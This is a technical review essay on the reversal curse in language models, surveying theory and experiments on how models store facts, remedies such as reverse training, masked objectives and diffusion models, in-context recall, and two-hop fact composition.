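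If each direction of a fact needs its own entry, the remedy is to write both entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* proposes an editing method that does this by installing keys from both sides of a statement.

### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

Nanda's argument is informal. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove a version of it for two simple models. In the simpler one, the score for y as the next token after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. A training step on the pair "x, y" mainly adds ηxyᵀ to Θ, where η is the step size. If the vectors have length one, this changes the two scores by

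forward: η(xᵀx)(yᵀy) = η

reverse: η(yᵀx)(yᵀx) = η(xᵀy)²

For random vectors with 1,000 entries, (xᵀy)² is about 0.001 on average, so the reverse score grows about a thousandth as fast as the forward one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the model can learn the forward direction arbitrarily well while remaining bad at the reverse. In a one-layer transformer, the probability of the right reverse answer never exceeds that of a random guess from the vocabulary. Both results hold even if the training data contains many other pairs in both directions.

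However, those other pairs can hardly help in the settings the proofs cover, because almost nothing the model learns about one pair can carry over to another. In the simpler model, the token vectors are fixed and nearly at right angles to each other. In the transformer, the analysis treats the score from each token to each other token as a separate weight.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer, which has no such restriction, on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Each entity was a single token. The model became nearly certain of the facts in its training data, but it did no better than guessing on the missing directions of the 60 pairs. This result is stronger evidence than the proofs, though 140 examples may be too few for the model to learn a general rule.

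One possible remedy is to change the loss so that it treats both directions alike, but a model trained that way might also learn "tall is John" from "John is tall". One analysis suggests that, to learn to produce A from B with the usual loss, a model needs training text in which B is followed by A.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reach a different conclusion about the remedy. They study a one-layer transformer that learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Its value and output matrices multiply to give one matrix, which we can divide into four blocks:

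| | Input: a wife's name | Input: a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores for wives' names** | Identity: Alice → Alice | Reverse: Bob → Alice |
| **Scores for husbands' names** | Forward: Alice → Bob | Identity: Bob → Bob |

Many matrices would give the right answers to the training questions. Gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. If the training data contains only forward facts, no husband's name appears as an input. The weights in the right-hand column then don't affect the answers to the training questions and can only add to the norm, so they end up at zero. Given "Bob" and "wife", the model therefore scores all the wives equally.

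Ma and colleagues prove that adding an "identity bridge", sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", can change this. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force the model to put positive weights in the identity blocks.

We can see why this affects the reverse block by shrinking each block to a single number. Let the forward weight be 1 and the reverse weight be q. If the identity weights are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + q, which is smallest when q = 0. If the identity weights are 2, the norm is about 4.12 when q = 0 and falls to its minimum of 4 when q = 1. The matrix with the smallest norm is now symmetric, so the reverse weight equals the forward one. The model has gained the reverse fact, which no sentence stated, because the symmetric matrix has a smaller nuclear norm.

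The model also needs to encode that "wife" is the reverse of "husband", and Ma and colleagues build this in by making one relation's vector the negative of the other's. They justify this with the well-known finding that word vectors often represent relations as directions. But building it in gives the model part of the rule it is supposed to learn.

In a one-layer transformer with ten pairs, the trained weights matched the theory, and the identity bridge let the model answer every reverse question. The bridge worked less well in a language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples, and plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. They had to rewrite them as questions such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice", and repeat each forward fact six times. The model then answered about 50 percent of reverse questions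 correctly, compared with about zero when it learned only forward facts.

No training question names Bob and asks for his wife. But if the model works out that Alice's husband is Bob, the rewritten question gives it practice at nearly the same task. The rewritten question also contains its own answer, so the model can learn to copy the name instead. Early in training, it nearly always answered that Bob's wife was Bob, and the researchers never fully eliminated this error.

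Accuracy fell sharply as names got longer. It was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50 percent for two-token names and about 10 percent for three-token names. The theory represents every person with a single vector, so it can't explain this difference.

### One person, two representations

The effect of name length is central to *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025). Wang and Sun first gave each entity (a person or thing) its own learned vector, so no name was made of several tokens. They trained standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers on facts using six relations and their inverses. The training data included both directions of every fact for one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact, chosen at random, for a separate set. They then tested the models on the directions left out.

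The models learned to reverse facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Always ranking the right answer first would give a score of 1, and always ranking it second would give 0.5. The reported scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever of many checkpoints did best on the test questions, but guessing among thousands of entities would give a score close to zero.

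Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and kept the same mix of facts. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0.0 percent, regardless of model depth. The drop must therefore have something to do with the names, and Wang and Sun propose two causes.

They call the first cause inconsistency. When "Mary Stone" appears in a question, the early layers combine the two tokens into a representation of her. When she is the answer, the late layers must build a representation that produces "Mary" and then "Stone". Nothing in ordinary training requires the two representations to match, so the model may have no single representation of Mary Stone that connects to both directions of a fact. This is the same problem as with e_B and u_B in the outer-product memory.

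The second cause is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity changes the representation of another. Suppose an MLP layer helps to build the representations a and b of two people, with neuron activations α and β. If g_a and g_b are the gradients for a and b, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η(αᵀα)g_a − η(αᵀβ)g_b

The first term is the intended change, and the second is interference. If α and β have length one and their dot product is 0.5, then a also receives half of the change intended for b. Similar names, such as Tom Smith and Tom Jones, are likely to activate many of the same neurons, even if the people have nothing else in common.

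To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun had the model predict the answer's vector instead of its tokens, following Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A few early layers turn each name into a vector, and the later layers make the prediction. The same early layers produce the vector for the question and the target for the answer, so an entity has the same representation in both roles.

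This model could reverse facts even though its entities had two-token names. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.86 with one early and one later layer, but fell to 0.23 with 3 early and 18 later layers, as we would expect if each layer adds more entanglement. The models also did worse when names overlapped more, and the deeper ones scored close to zero when 20 entities shared each first name and each surname.

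Wider layers helped only a little. Wang and Sun got a much larger improvement from a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few neurons are active at once, so different names share few neurons. The memory layer had about as many effective weights as the wider layers, so the improvement didn't come from extra capacity. But adding memory layers to a standard transformer without the new prediction target didn't help. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the first obstacle, and entanglement matters once inconsistency is resolved.

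These experiments show that better representations of entities can remove the curse, but the researchers supplied much of the improvement themselves. They told the model where each name's representation was, and their memory layer relies on every entity having exactly one name. Both conditions would be harder to meet in ordinary text, where one person may be called "Mary Stone", "Dr Stone" or "his wife".

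### Does practice with other facts explain the difference?

Wang and Sun's first result contradicts Nanda's suggestion that a transformer has no reasonable way to implement the symmetry. One possible way is to give each entity a single vector for both roles and to represent each relation as a matrix. If R is the matrix for "husband", then

yᵀRx = xᵀRᵀy

The left side scores y as the husband of x. The right side scores x as the wife of y, if the model uses the transpose of R for "wife". The model can then learn a new marriage by adjusting the two people's vectors, and the reverse fact follows. The simpler proof by Zhu and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes the vectors are fixed. Nanda's argument doesn't cover it either, because it assumes the fact is stored in weights that map one name to the other.

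Some transformers seem to learn this structure. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data included who was whose son or daughter but not who was whose father or mother. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. They differed in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training and so penalises complicated solutions. Models with little weight decay failed to infer the missing parents, while some with more got nearly all of them right.

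In the successful models, a matrix fitted to "husband" also worked for "wife" when the researchers transposed it. When Kim and colleagues changed one MLP matrix to give a woman a new husband, these models also named her as his wife and him as her children's father. The other models named the new husband but got almost none of the related facts right. The one-way edits in ordinary language models may therefore reflect how those models represent people, rather than a limit on what an edit to a single matrix can do.

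People in this experiment had full names such as "Emily Scott Wall", so multi-token names don't always prevent a model from reversing a fact. But family members shared their middle and last names, and knowing the family and the relation narrowed the answer to three people, while Wang and Sun's models had to choose among tens of thousands of entities.

Both positive results come from models that were also trained on many other facts in both directions. These facts probably matter, because nothing else in the training data shows that one relation is the inverse of another. But they can't explain the whole difference, since several models that failed were trained on two-way facts too. Zhu and colleagues used 140 two-way pairs, and the experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li also included two-way facts. Wang and Sun's own models with two-token names were trained on the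 same mix of facts as the successful ones but scored zero.

The hardest difference to explain is the one between Wang and Sun's successful models and the 24-layer model of Zhu and colleagues, because both used a single token or vector for each entity. One possible explanation is the amount of training on facts in both directions, since even Wang and Sun's smallest dataset had 2,500 entities with such facts. Another is that each of their entities appeared in facts with six relations. The direction of each one-way fact was random, so only about 3 percent of the test entities would have appeared solely as subjects or solely as answers. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, every entity belonged to just one pair, so an entity from a one-way pair appeared only before the relation or only after it, and training did little to connect the two roles. No experiment has separated these possibilities, but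 a fairly simple one could do so by giving each entity in Zhu and colleagues' smaller dataset several relations.

The model thus seems to learn the rule from the two-way facts, but whether it applies the rule to a new fact depends on how it represents entities. This is consistent with Nanda's view of ordinary language models, where the two directions mostly behave like separate lookups, but not with Nanda's view of what a transformer can learn.

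### Recall that starts from names

The explanations so far concern what a model stores, but Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that how a model searches for a fact also matters. They fine-tuned six chat models on facts about the invented celebrities from the original experiments, then asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows Mistral-7B's scores in percent. For open questions, the score is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the model's response.

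| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 91.5 | 74.7 |
| Name, then description | Description | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| Description, then name | Name | 5.8 | 24.2 |
| Description, then name | Description | 94.2 | 22.3 |

On open-ended questions, the model shows the usual reversal curse. But when the name came first in training, the model could pick the right name for a description from four options. A one-way lookup would be enough for this, since the model could start from each name and check whether its description fits. Lin and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the model understands that the name and the description are equivalent.

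More surprisingly, the last row shows that the model could name a person from a description when it had no options, but did no better than guessing when it had to choose from four names. The description was still in the question, so a lookup from description to name should have worked. The other five models showed the same pattern.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models prefer to start recall from a name. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name at least 70 percent of the time, even for people whose descriptions had come first in training. In one case, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, but the right answer was Uriah Hawthorne. For real celebrities, models without the extra training started with the name more than 90 percent of the time. Name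 tokens also affected the answer more than description tokens did in the middle and later layers, according to a separate measure based on attention weights and their gradients.

The preference was hard to change. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 3, and added practice questions about other people, some with the reasoning written out. The practice questions improved answers about those people but not about people the questions didn't cover. The researchers conclude that rewriting training documents so that names come first may be the most effective remedy.

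That would help a model check a name it is given, but not find one on its own. The models that learned names first still scored below 4 percent on open questions that gave only the description.

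## When training removes the reversal curse, does the model hold one fact or two?

A model can learn to answer reverse questions if its training makes it work out the earlier part of a statement from the later part. Researchers have done this by reversing the text, hiding words for the model to fill in, and using models that don't generate text from left to right. Correct answers to both forward and reverse questions don't show whether the model has one entry that it can read from either end or two entries, one that leads from Daphne Barrington to her film and another that leads from the film to her.

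### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. A reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with his mother's name and ends with his own, so the model trains on predicting his name after hers. The model still predicts from left to right, and treats reversed text much like a second language.

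Reversed training text has to keep names intact. If reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", the model learns to write her name backwards, which helps little when it has to write the name forwards. In a test with invented two-word names, reversing the order of all the words raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0 to 95.8 percent, but with five-word names accuracy reached only 2.0 percent. Keeping names intact gave 100 percent at every length tested. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also gave 100 percent, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

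Golovneva and colleagues also tested reverse training on the biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. When the reversed text kept names intact, the model recalled 99 percent of full names from all six attributes, up from zero, but it still recalled none from the birth date alone. The name comes last in a reversed biography, so the model seems to learn to produce it from the combination of all the attributes before it. Reverse training therefore adds an entry with its own cue, and a question that supplies only part of that cue can still fail.

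The gains were smaller for real people. Given ten tries, a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in both directions, could name the celebrity child of 10.4 percent of parents. A model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction did so for 3.9 percent. The reverse-trained model scored about two points lower on standard benchmarks because its training data contained only half as much distinct text.

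### Filling in blanks

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, changed the training objective instead of the text. They used GLM, a language model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned it on names followed by descriptions, then tested whether it could name the person from the description. The 2-billion-weight version did so 88 percent of the time when fine-tuned to fill in blanks, and never when fine-tuned to predict the next token. For the 10-billion-weight version, the figures were 74 percent and zero.

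A method called BICO adapts Llama to a similar objective. During fine-tuning, it removes the causal mask and hides 15 percent of the tokens for the model to predict. About half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction, so that the model keeps its ability to generate text. The causal mask is restored when the model answers questions, so the model needs to attend in both directions only during training.

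Masked fine-tuning does not change the causal mask, even during training. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) give the model a copy of a text with some tokens hidden and train it to write out the full text. If the copy contains "___ directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the film's title is already in the model's context when it has to write the director's name. They hide between 5 and 95 percent of the tokens in each copy, chosen at random.

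Two controls suggest that the method works only when the model has to infer the hidden words. When Pan and colleagues replaced the copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they hid nothing, the model could copy the text, and the method failed completely.

The table compares percentage scores on questions about the invented celebrities from the original experiments. In training, the name came before the description. The questions gave the description and asked for the name.

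| Remedy | Tested by | Model | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text, names intact | Golovneva and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 89.7 |
| Reversed text, random segments | Golovneva and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| BICO | Lv and colleagues | Llama 7B | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Masked fine-tuning | Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 99.6 |

We shouldn't rank the remedies by these scores, because the studies used different models and scored answers differently. Pan and colleagues, for example, measured the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response. Their result in the table comes from training on many wordings of each fact, but training on a single wording still reached 94.9 percent. In their tests, reverse training with names intact reached only 12.5 percent, apparently also with one wording per fact.

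Masked fine-tuning also worked on more natural text. On Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on reverse questions from 28 to 93 percent. Rewording the articles without changing the order of information raised the score only to 40 percent, and changing the order as well raised it to 63 percent.

Producing a description from a name was harder when the training text put the description first. Training on reversed text with names kept intact reached 6 percent with Llama-2 7B, because the reversal scrambled the words of the description. Reversing the text in random segments, which can keep a description together, reached 70 percent. BICO made the right description more likely, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because models have learned to expect many possible descriptions for any one name.

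### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA, learn mainly by filling in blanks from the words on both sides. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the next line 82.7 percent of the time and the previous line 34.3 percent. LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4 percent. The gap between LLaDA's two scores is small partly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at giving the next line, but it was still better at giving the previous line.

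In a fairer comparison, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned five models on the same pairs of parents and children, always in one order. The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream answered 44 to 54 percent of the reverse questions correctly, while a Llama and two Qwen models answered between 0.5 and 16 percent correctly.

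Diffusion models are still partly subject to the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements like "A's parent is B". It then correctly answered 92 percent of questions like "Who is A's parent?", but 47 percent of those like "Who is B's child?" and 25 percent of those like "Whose parent is B?" Direction doesn't explain the whole drop, since LLaDA also answered only 24 percent of questions like "Whose child is A?", where the answer is again B. But when LLaDA learned the chief executives of companies, it correctly answered 84 percent of direct questions and less than 1 percent of reverse ones.

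He and colleagues attribute the last result to unbalanced data, but their training procedure could also explain it. LLaDA first trained on the statements for three passes with random words hidden. It then trained on questions and answers for 50 passes with only the answer hidden, so this much longer stage never required it to predict A from B.

### One entry for two word orders

It isn't obvious why filling in blanks should help with reverse questions at all. If training hides the first part of "A is B", the model learns to produce A in "___ is B". A reverse question puts the blank on the other side, as in "B is ___". Jeon and colleagues explain how practice with one could help with the other in a one-layer diffusion model. If the blank is at position i and B is at position j, B adds

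α_ij × Y_AB

to the score of A. Here α_ij is the attention weight from the blank to B. Y_AB measures how strongly B as input supports A as output, and comes from multiplying the embedding, value and output matrices. Most current models use position to compute attention scores but leave it out of the values, so Y_AB is the same wherever B stands. Suppose training raises it to 6. If the blank gives B a weight of 0.8 in the training order and 0.5 in the other order, B adds 4.8 to the score of A in the first case and 3 in the second.

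Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on "___ is B" increases Y_AB. They also prove, under fairly strong statistical assumptions, that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated. In the proofs by Zhu and colleagues, next-token prediction on "A is B" increases only Y_BA, which supports B when the input is A.

Their experiments with one-layer models support this account. On ten-token sequences, a diffusion model using RoPE, the usual way of encoding position, answered 43 percent of reverse queries correctly. When they instead added position to the token vectors, so that it also affected the values, accuracy was 11.5 percent. With ALiBi, whose attention scores in the two orders differ only by a constant, accuracy was 99.8 percent. A one-layer model trained on next-token prediction scored zero.

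This is a form of retrieval in which attention finds B and the matrices supply A. The entry works in either word order, but it only leads from B to A. To get from A to B, the model needs a separate number, Y_BA, which it learns from different blanks. Training a model to fill in blanks can therefore remove the reversal curse even though the model stores the two directions separately.

### Signs of two entries

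Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a two-way entry in trained models. They compared next-token prediction, masked fine-tuning and masked language modelling. The last is the objective used to train BERT, and it lets the model see the text on both sides of a hidden token. The training data included many facts in both directions but gave the test facts only as "A > B", where > stands for a relation. The models then had to complete "B <" with A, where < stands for the inverse relation. Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to zero. The table gives the scores for the other two objectives on three of the four datasets.

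| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, they hid only the relation or B. In masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write A, but it could copy A from the preceding text. Evidently, seeing A and B together was not enough to remove the reversal curse, and the model had to be trained to work out A from B.

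In another experiment, researchers trained a model with masked language modelling, hiding A and the relation but never B. The model saw B in every training example, yet it never completed "A >" with B. It therefore seems that a model needs training on the direct question as well as the reverse one.

The successful models learned more than an association between A and B. When the prompt was "B >", which puts B in the wrong role, they never answered A. The one-layer theory can't explain this, because in that theory B supports A whatever the relation is. The entries in these models must also depend on the relation.

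Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations of the models' MLP neurons, which may work as the keys of a memory, for the two directions at the position where the model gives its answer. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. If both directions used the same memory entry, we might expect their activations to be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. On average over 20 facts, the activations for the two directions remained far apart under both objectives.

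Two vectors can be far apart and still be related in a consistent way. In many models, the step from "man" to "king" is similar to the step from "woman" to "queen". To test whether a consistent step also links a fact to its reverse, the researchers subtracted the reverse fact's activations from the forward fact's. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between the forward fact and some other fact. After masked fine-tuning, the probe did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated or shared only the relation. After masked language modelling, it mainly failed when the other fact had the same source, A. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

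The training experiments support that conclusion better than the measurements of activations do. At the answer position, one prompt has to produce B and the other A, so the activations could differ even if both answers came from the same entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can't rule out a nonlinear link between the two directions, but it could also miss a linear one. For example, if reversing a fact swapped the two halves of its vector, (u, v) would become (v, u). The difference, (u − v, v − u), would point in a different direction for every fact, so the probe would find no common step even though the same linear rule reverses them all.

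The probe may also have been too weak. After masked fine-tuning, it couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two facts with the same relation, even though the first pair uses different relation words and the second uses the same one. Masked fine-tuning groups facts more strongly by their source according to the distances, but masked language modelling does according to the probe. On the two natural-language datasets in the table, the objectives were used with different models, BERT-Large with 340 million weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, so we can't attribute the differences in accuracy to the objective. Both models are small by current standards.

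### How to recognise a two-way entry

A two-way entry would use the same stored information to answer both questions. Kim and colleagues' models that learned to reverse facts come close to this, since transposing the relation matrix made it work in reverse. The identity bridge and Wang and Sun's redesigned model are also attempts to connect the two directions.

The most direct test is to edit the fact in one direction and check whether the answer in the other direction also changes. It should if both answers come from one entry, as it did in Kim and colleagues' models. Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't run this test on their models. It would avoid the problems with distances and probes because the result doesn't depend on how the model arranges its activations.

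Another test uses gradients. A small training step on the direct question changes the loss on the reverse question by about

−η (g_direct · g_reverse)

where η is the step size and the two vectors are the gradients of the two losses. If the questions share an entry, the dot product should be positive, so that practice with one also improves the other. Jeon and colleagues found positive alignment between gradients in LLaDA and Dream, but both of their queries asked for A given B. A test for a two-way entry would have to compare the gradient for producing B from A with the one for producing A from B.

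Both tests need a comparison with other facts about A and B, because an edit or a training step might change how the model recognises either entity in general. That would affect both answers even if the model stored two separate facts.

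## Why are facts in the prompt easier to reverse and combine than facts in the weights?

Even a model that needs two entries in its weights for the two directions of a fact can usually reverse that fact when it reads it in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". By the time the model has processed "Pfeiffer", attention can have brought the son's name to that position, which then holds information about both people. If the question names Tom Cruise, a later head can match his name there and copy hers. If the question names Mary Lee Pfeiffer, a head can match her name and copy his. (The causal mask rules this out at "Cruise", because the mother's name comes later.)

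When a model is trained on a sentence that gives a man's name and then a woman's, it only learns to recall her name from his, because training fixes the cue before the question is known. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can still read it when the question arrives, so it can use either name as the cue.

### The same facts, learned in two ways

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. One dataset contained 3,600 sentences about the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. The researchers gave the model a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with those of three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model's score was nearly perfect with the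 whole dataset in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning.

That is far worse than guessing, so missing knowledge alone can't explain it. The training data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always favoured the names it had been trained to produce. This bias could have hidden a small amount of learning about the right name, although Berglund and colleagues had looked for such learning in GPT-3 and found none.

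The prompt also beat fine-tuning on 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but by a smaller margin. Unfamiliar words are probably part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using the prompt.

Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, all under invented names, in 2,200 short articles. This time, fine-tuning let the model reverse some facts, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts, as someone who has read that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds. The model again did better with articles in its prompt, even though the prompt held only an eighth of them. But the prompt hardly helped with categories for which the articles gave a single fact, and a smaller Gemini model was worse at some inferences from the prompt than after fine-tuning.

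Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases better. The weights can evidently hold these conclusions if a model first draws them from text in its prompt.

### Bringing training text back

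In a second paper, *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) ask whether training text becomes usable again when it appears in the prompt. The title comes from early experiments with rats. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but went straight to it later when they needed it. The researchers argue that language models mostly lack this ability to learn things that only become useful later, for a different task.

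Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The training data also included the reverse of all but 200 of these facts ("fep are meeker than dax"), and an eighth of the documents showed both directions of a fact together. The models could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction, and they could reverse facts in the prompt. But they scored close to zero when asked for the 200 missing reversals from memory.

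This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's transformers, which did learn to reverse new facts when each entity had its own vector. Many two-way facts and several relations per entity don't seem to be enough, since the models in *Latent learning* had 19,800 two-way facts and 20 pairs of relations and still failed to reverse new facts. Differences in training may matter, such as the weight decay that made Kim and colleagues' models succeed.

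The researchers then trained and tested models with old documents at the start of the prompt. At least one contained the relevant fact in its forward direction, and the rest were irrelevant. These models answered the reverse questions very well. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did larger training batches.

A second task used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The models saw every codebook's full definition, but for some codebooks they never practised encoding certain symbols. They could recite the definitions and could encode those symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but not from memory. Bringing the definition back into the prompt solved this problem too.

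Retrieved text helped much less if the models had never practised using information within a single document. When no training document showed both directions of a fact together, accuracy on reverse questions was only about 12 percent, even with the right text in the prompt. Accuracy on the codebook task was about 6 percent without the equivalent practice. Attention therefore has to learn how to reverse a sentence, but the skill then carries over to new sentences in the prompt. In these models, practice at reversing facts from memory did not carry over to new facts in the same way.

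The experiments leave out the hardest part, finding the relevant document, because the researchers chose it themselves. They call this "oracle" retrieval and present it as a test only of what retrieved text can do. The benefit was also smaller in a maze task, where the model had to reach objects it had passed but never had as goals.

### Two facts in a row

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. In the terms of *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the bridge is the value that the first lookup returns, and it combines with the next relation to form the key for the second lookup.

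Reversal fails because the weights lack a link from B to A. In a two-hop question, both links exist and point the right way, so a failure must have another cause. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) propose that the model often identifies the bridge, here Lennon, too late. Single-fact recall usually starts in early layers at the last token of the subject's name. But Lennon's name isn't in the prompt, so the early layers can't start from it. If the model identifies him at layer 12 but only layers 5 to 10 can supply his wife's name, those layers have already run.

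They built a dataset of 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since those might not need both facts. To find out when the bridge appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into another prompt and has the model describe what the vector represents.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first became readable at the end of "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but answered incorrectly. The difference fits the theory, but in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The bridge was also readable about as often in failures (41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model) as in successes (46 to 75 percent), so failing to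 find it can't explain most of the errors.

Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the model's failures with a method called back-patching. They took the vector at one position from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This repaired 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. They note that the method isn't yet practical because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Some repairs may also have helped with the first hop instead of the second.

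### Is layer order the whole problem?

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested the layer-order theory by controlling where a model learned each fact. They first fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included two-hop questions with answers for 450 such pairs, but only the single facts for another 243. The models learned the facts in the second group and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without that step, they did no better than guessing on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

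If layer order were the only obstacle, and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order by luck. To put every pair in the right order, the researchers trained only the first 12 or so layers of Llama on the first fact in each pair, and only the next 12 on the second. Two-hop accuracy didn't improve. This training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test, but a two-hop score near chance still suggests that there is another obstacle besides layer order.

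Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently when she is an answer than when she is the subject of a question. The first hop produces the answer version, but the second hop requires the subject version. Wang and Sun blame a similar mismatch for the reversal curse. Such a mismatch would also explain why the layer-by-layer training failed, because storing a fact in the right layers doesn't help if the first hop's output can't retrieve it.

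Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for both ideas in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as the second hop in some training question. It failed if it had seen that fact only on its own, even though its lower layers still produced a usable bridge. When the researchers replaced the bridge's vector with one from another fact about the same entity, the model still gave the right answer.

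The two-hop errors came from the upper layers, which had not learned the necessary facts. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear function could reproduce this conversion almost perfectly. Single-fact recall therefore did not require the upper layers to store the facts. Training these layers on the missing facts, with internal vectors as input, substantially improved two-hop accuracy. Looping, which runs the same four layers twice, also substantially improved it, because the second pass can use what those layers learned for the first.

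Looping doesn't always work, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used questions whose bridge had never appeared in any two-hop training example. This test is harder than the other study's, where a bridge could appear in training questions about its other facts. An ordinary transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then built three designs that convert the bridge into a token's starting vector before the second pass. Two were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When one was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts.

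A model may also learn the combination of two facts as a separate, third fact. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could recall 97 percent of single facts but answered almost no questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on these questions to as much as 76 percent for those people, but it stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else.

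Sentences that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend worked well, but sentences naming the friend didn't help on their own. We would expect this if the model stored a direct link from the person to the birthday, and Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the model learned associations specific to those people. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone.

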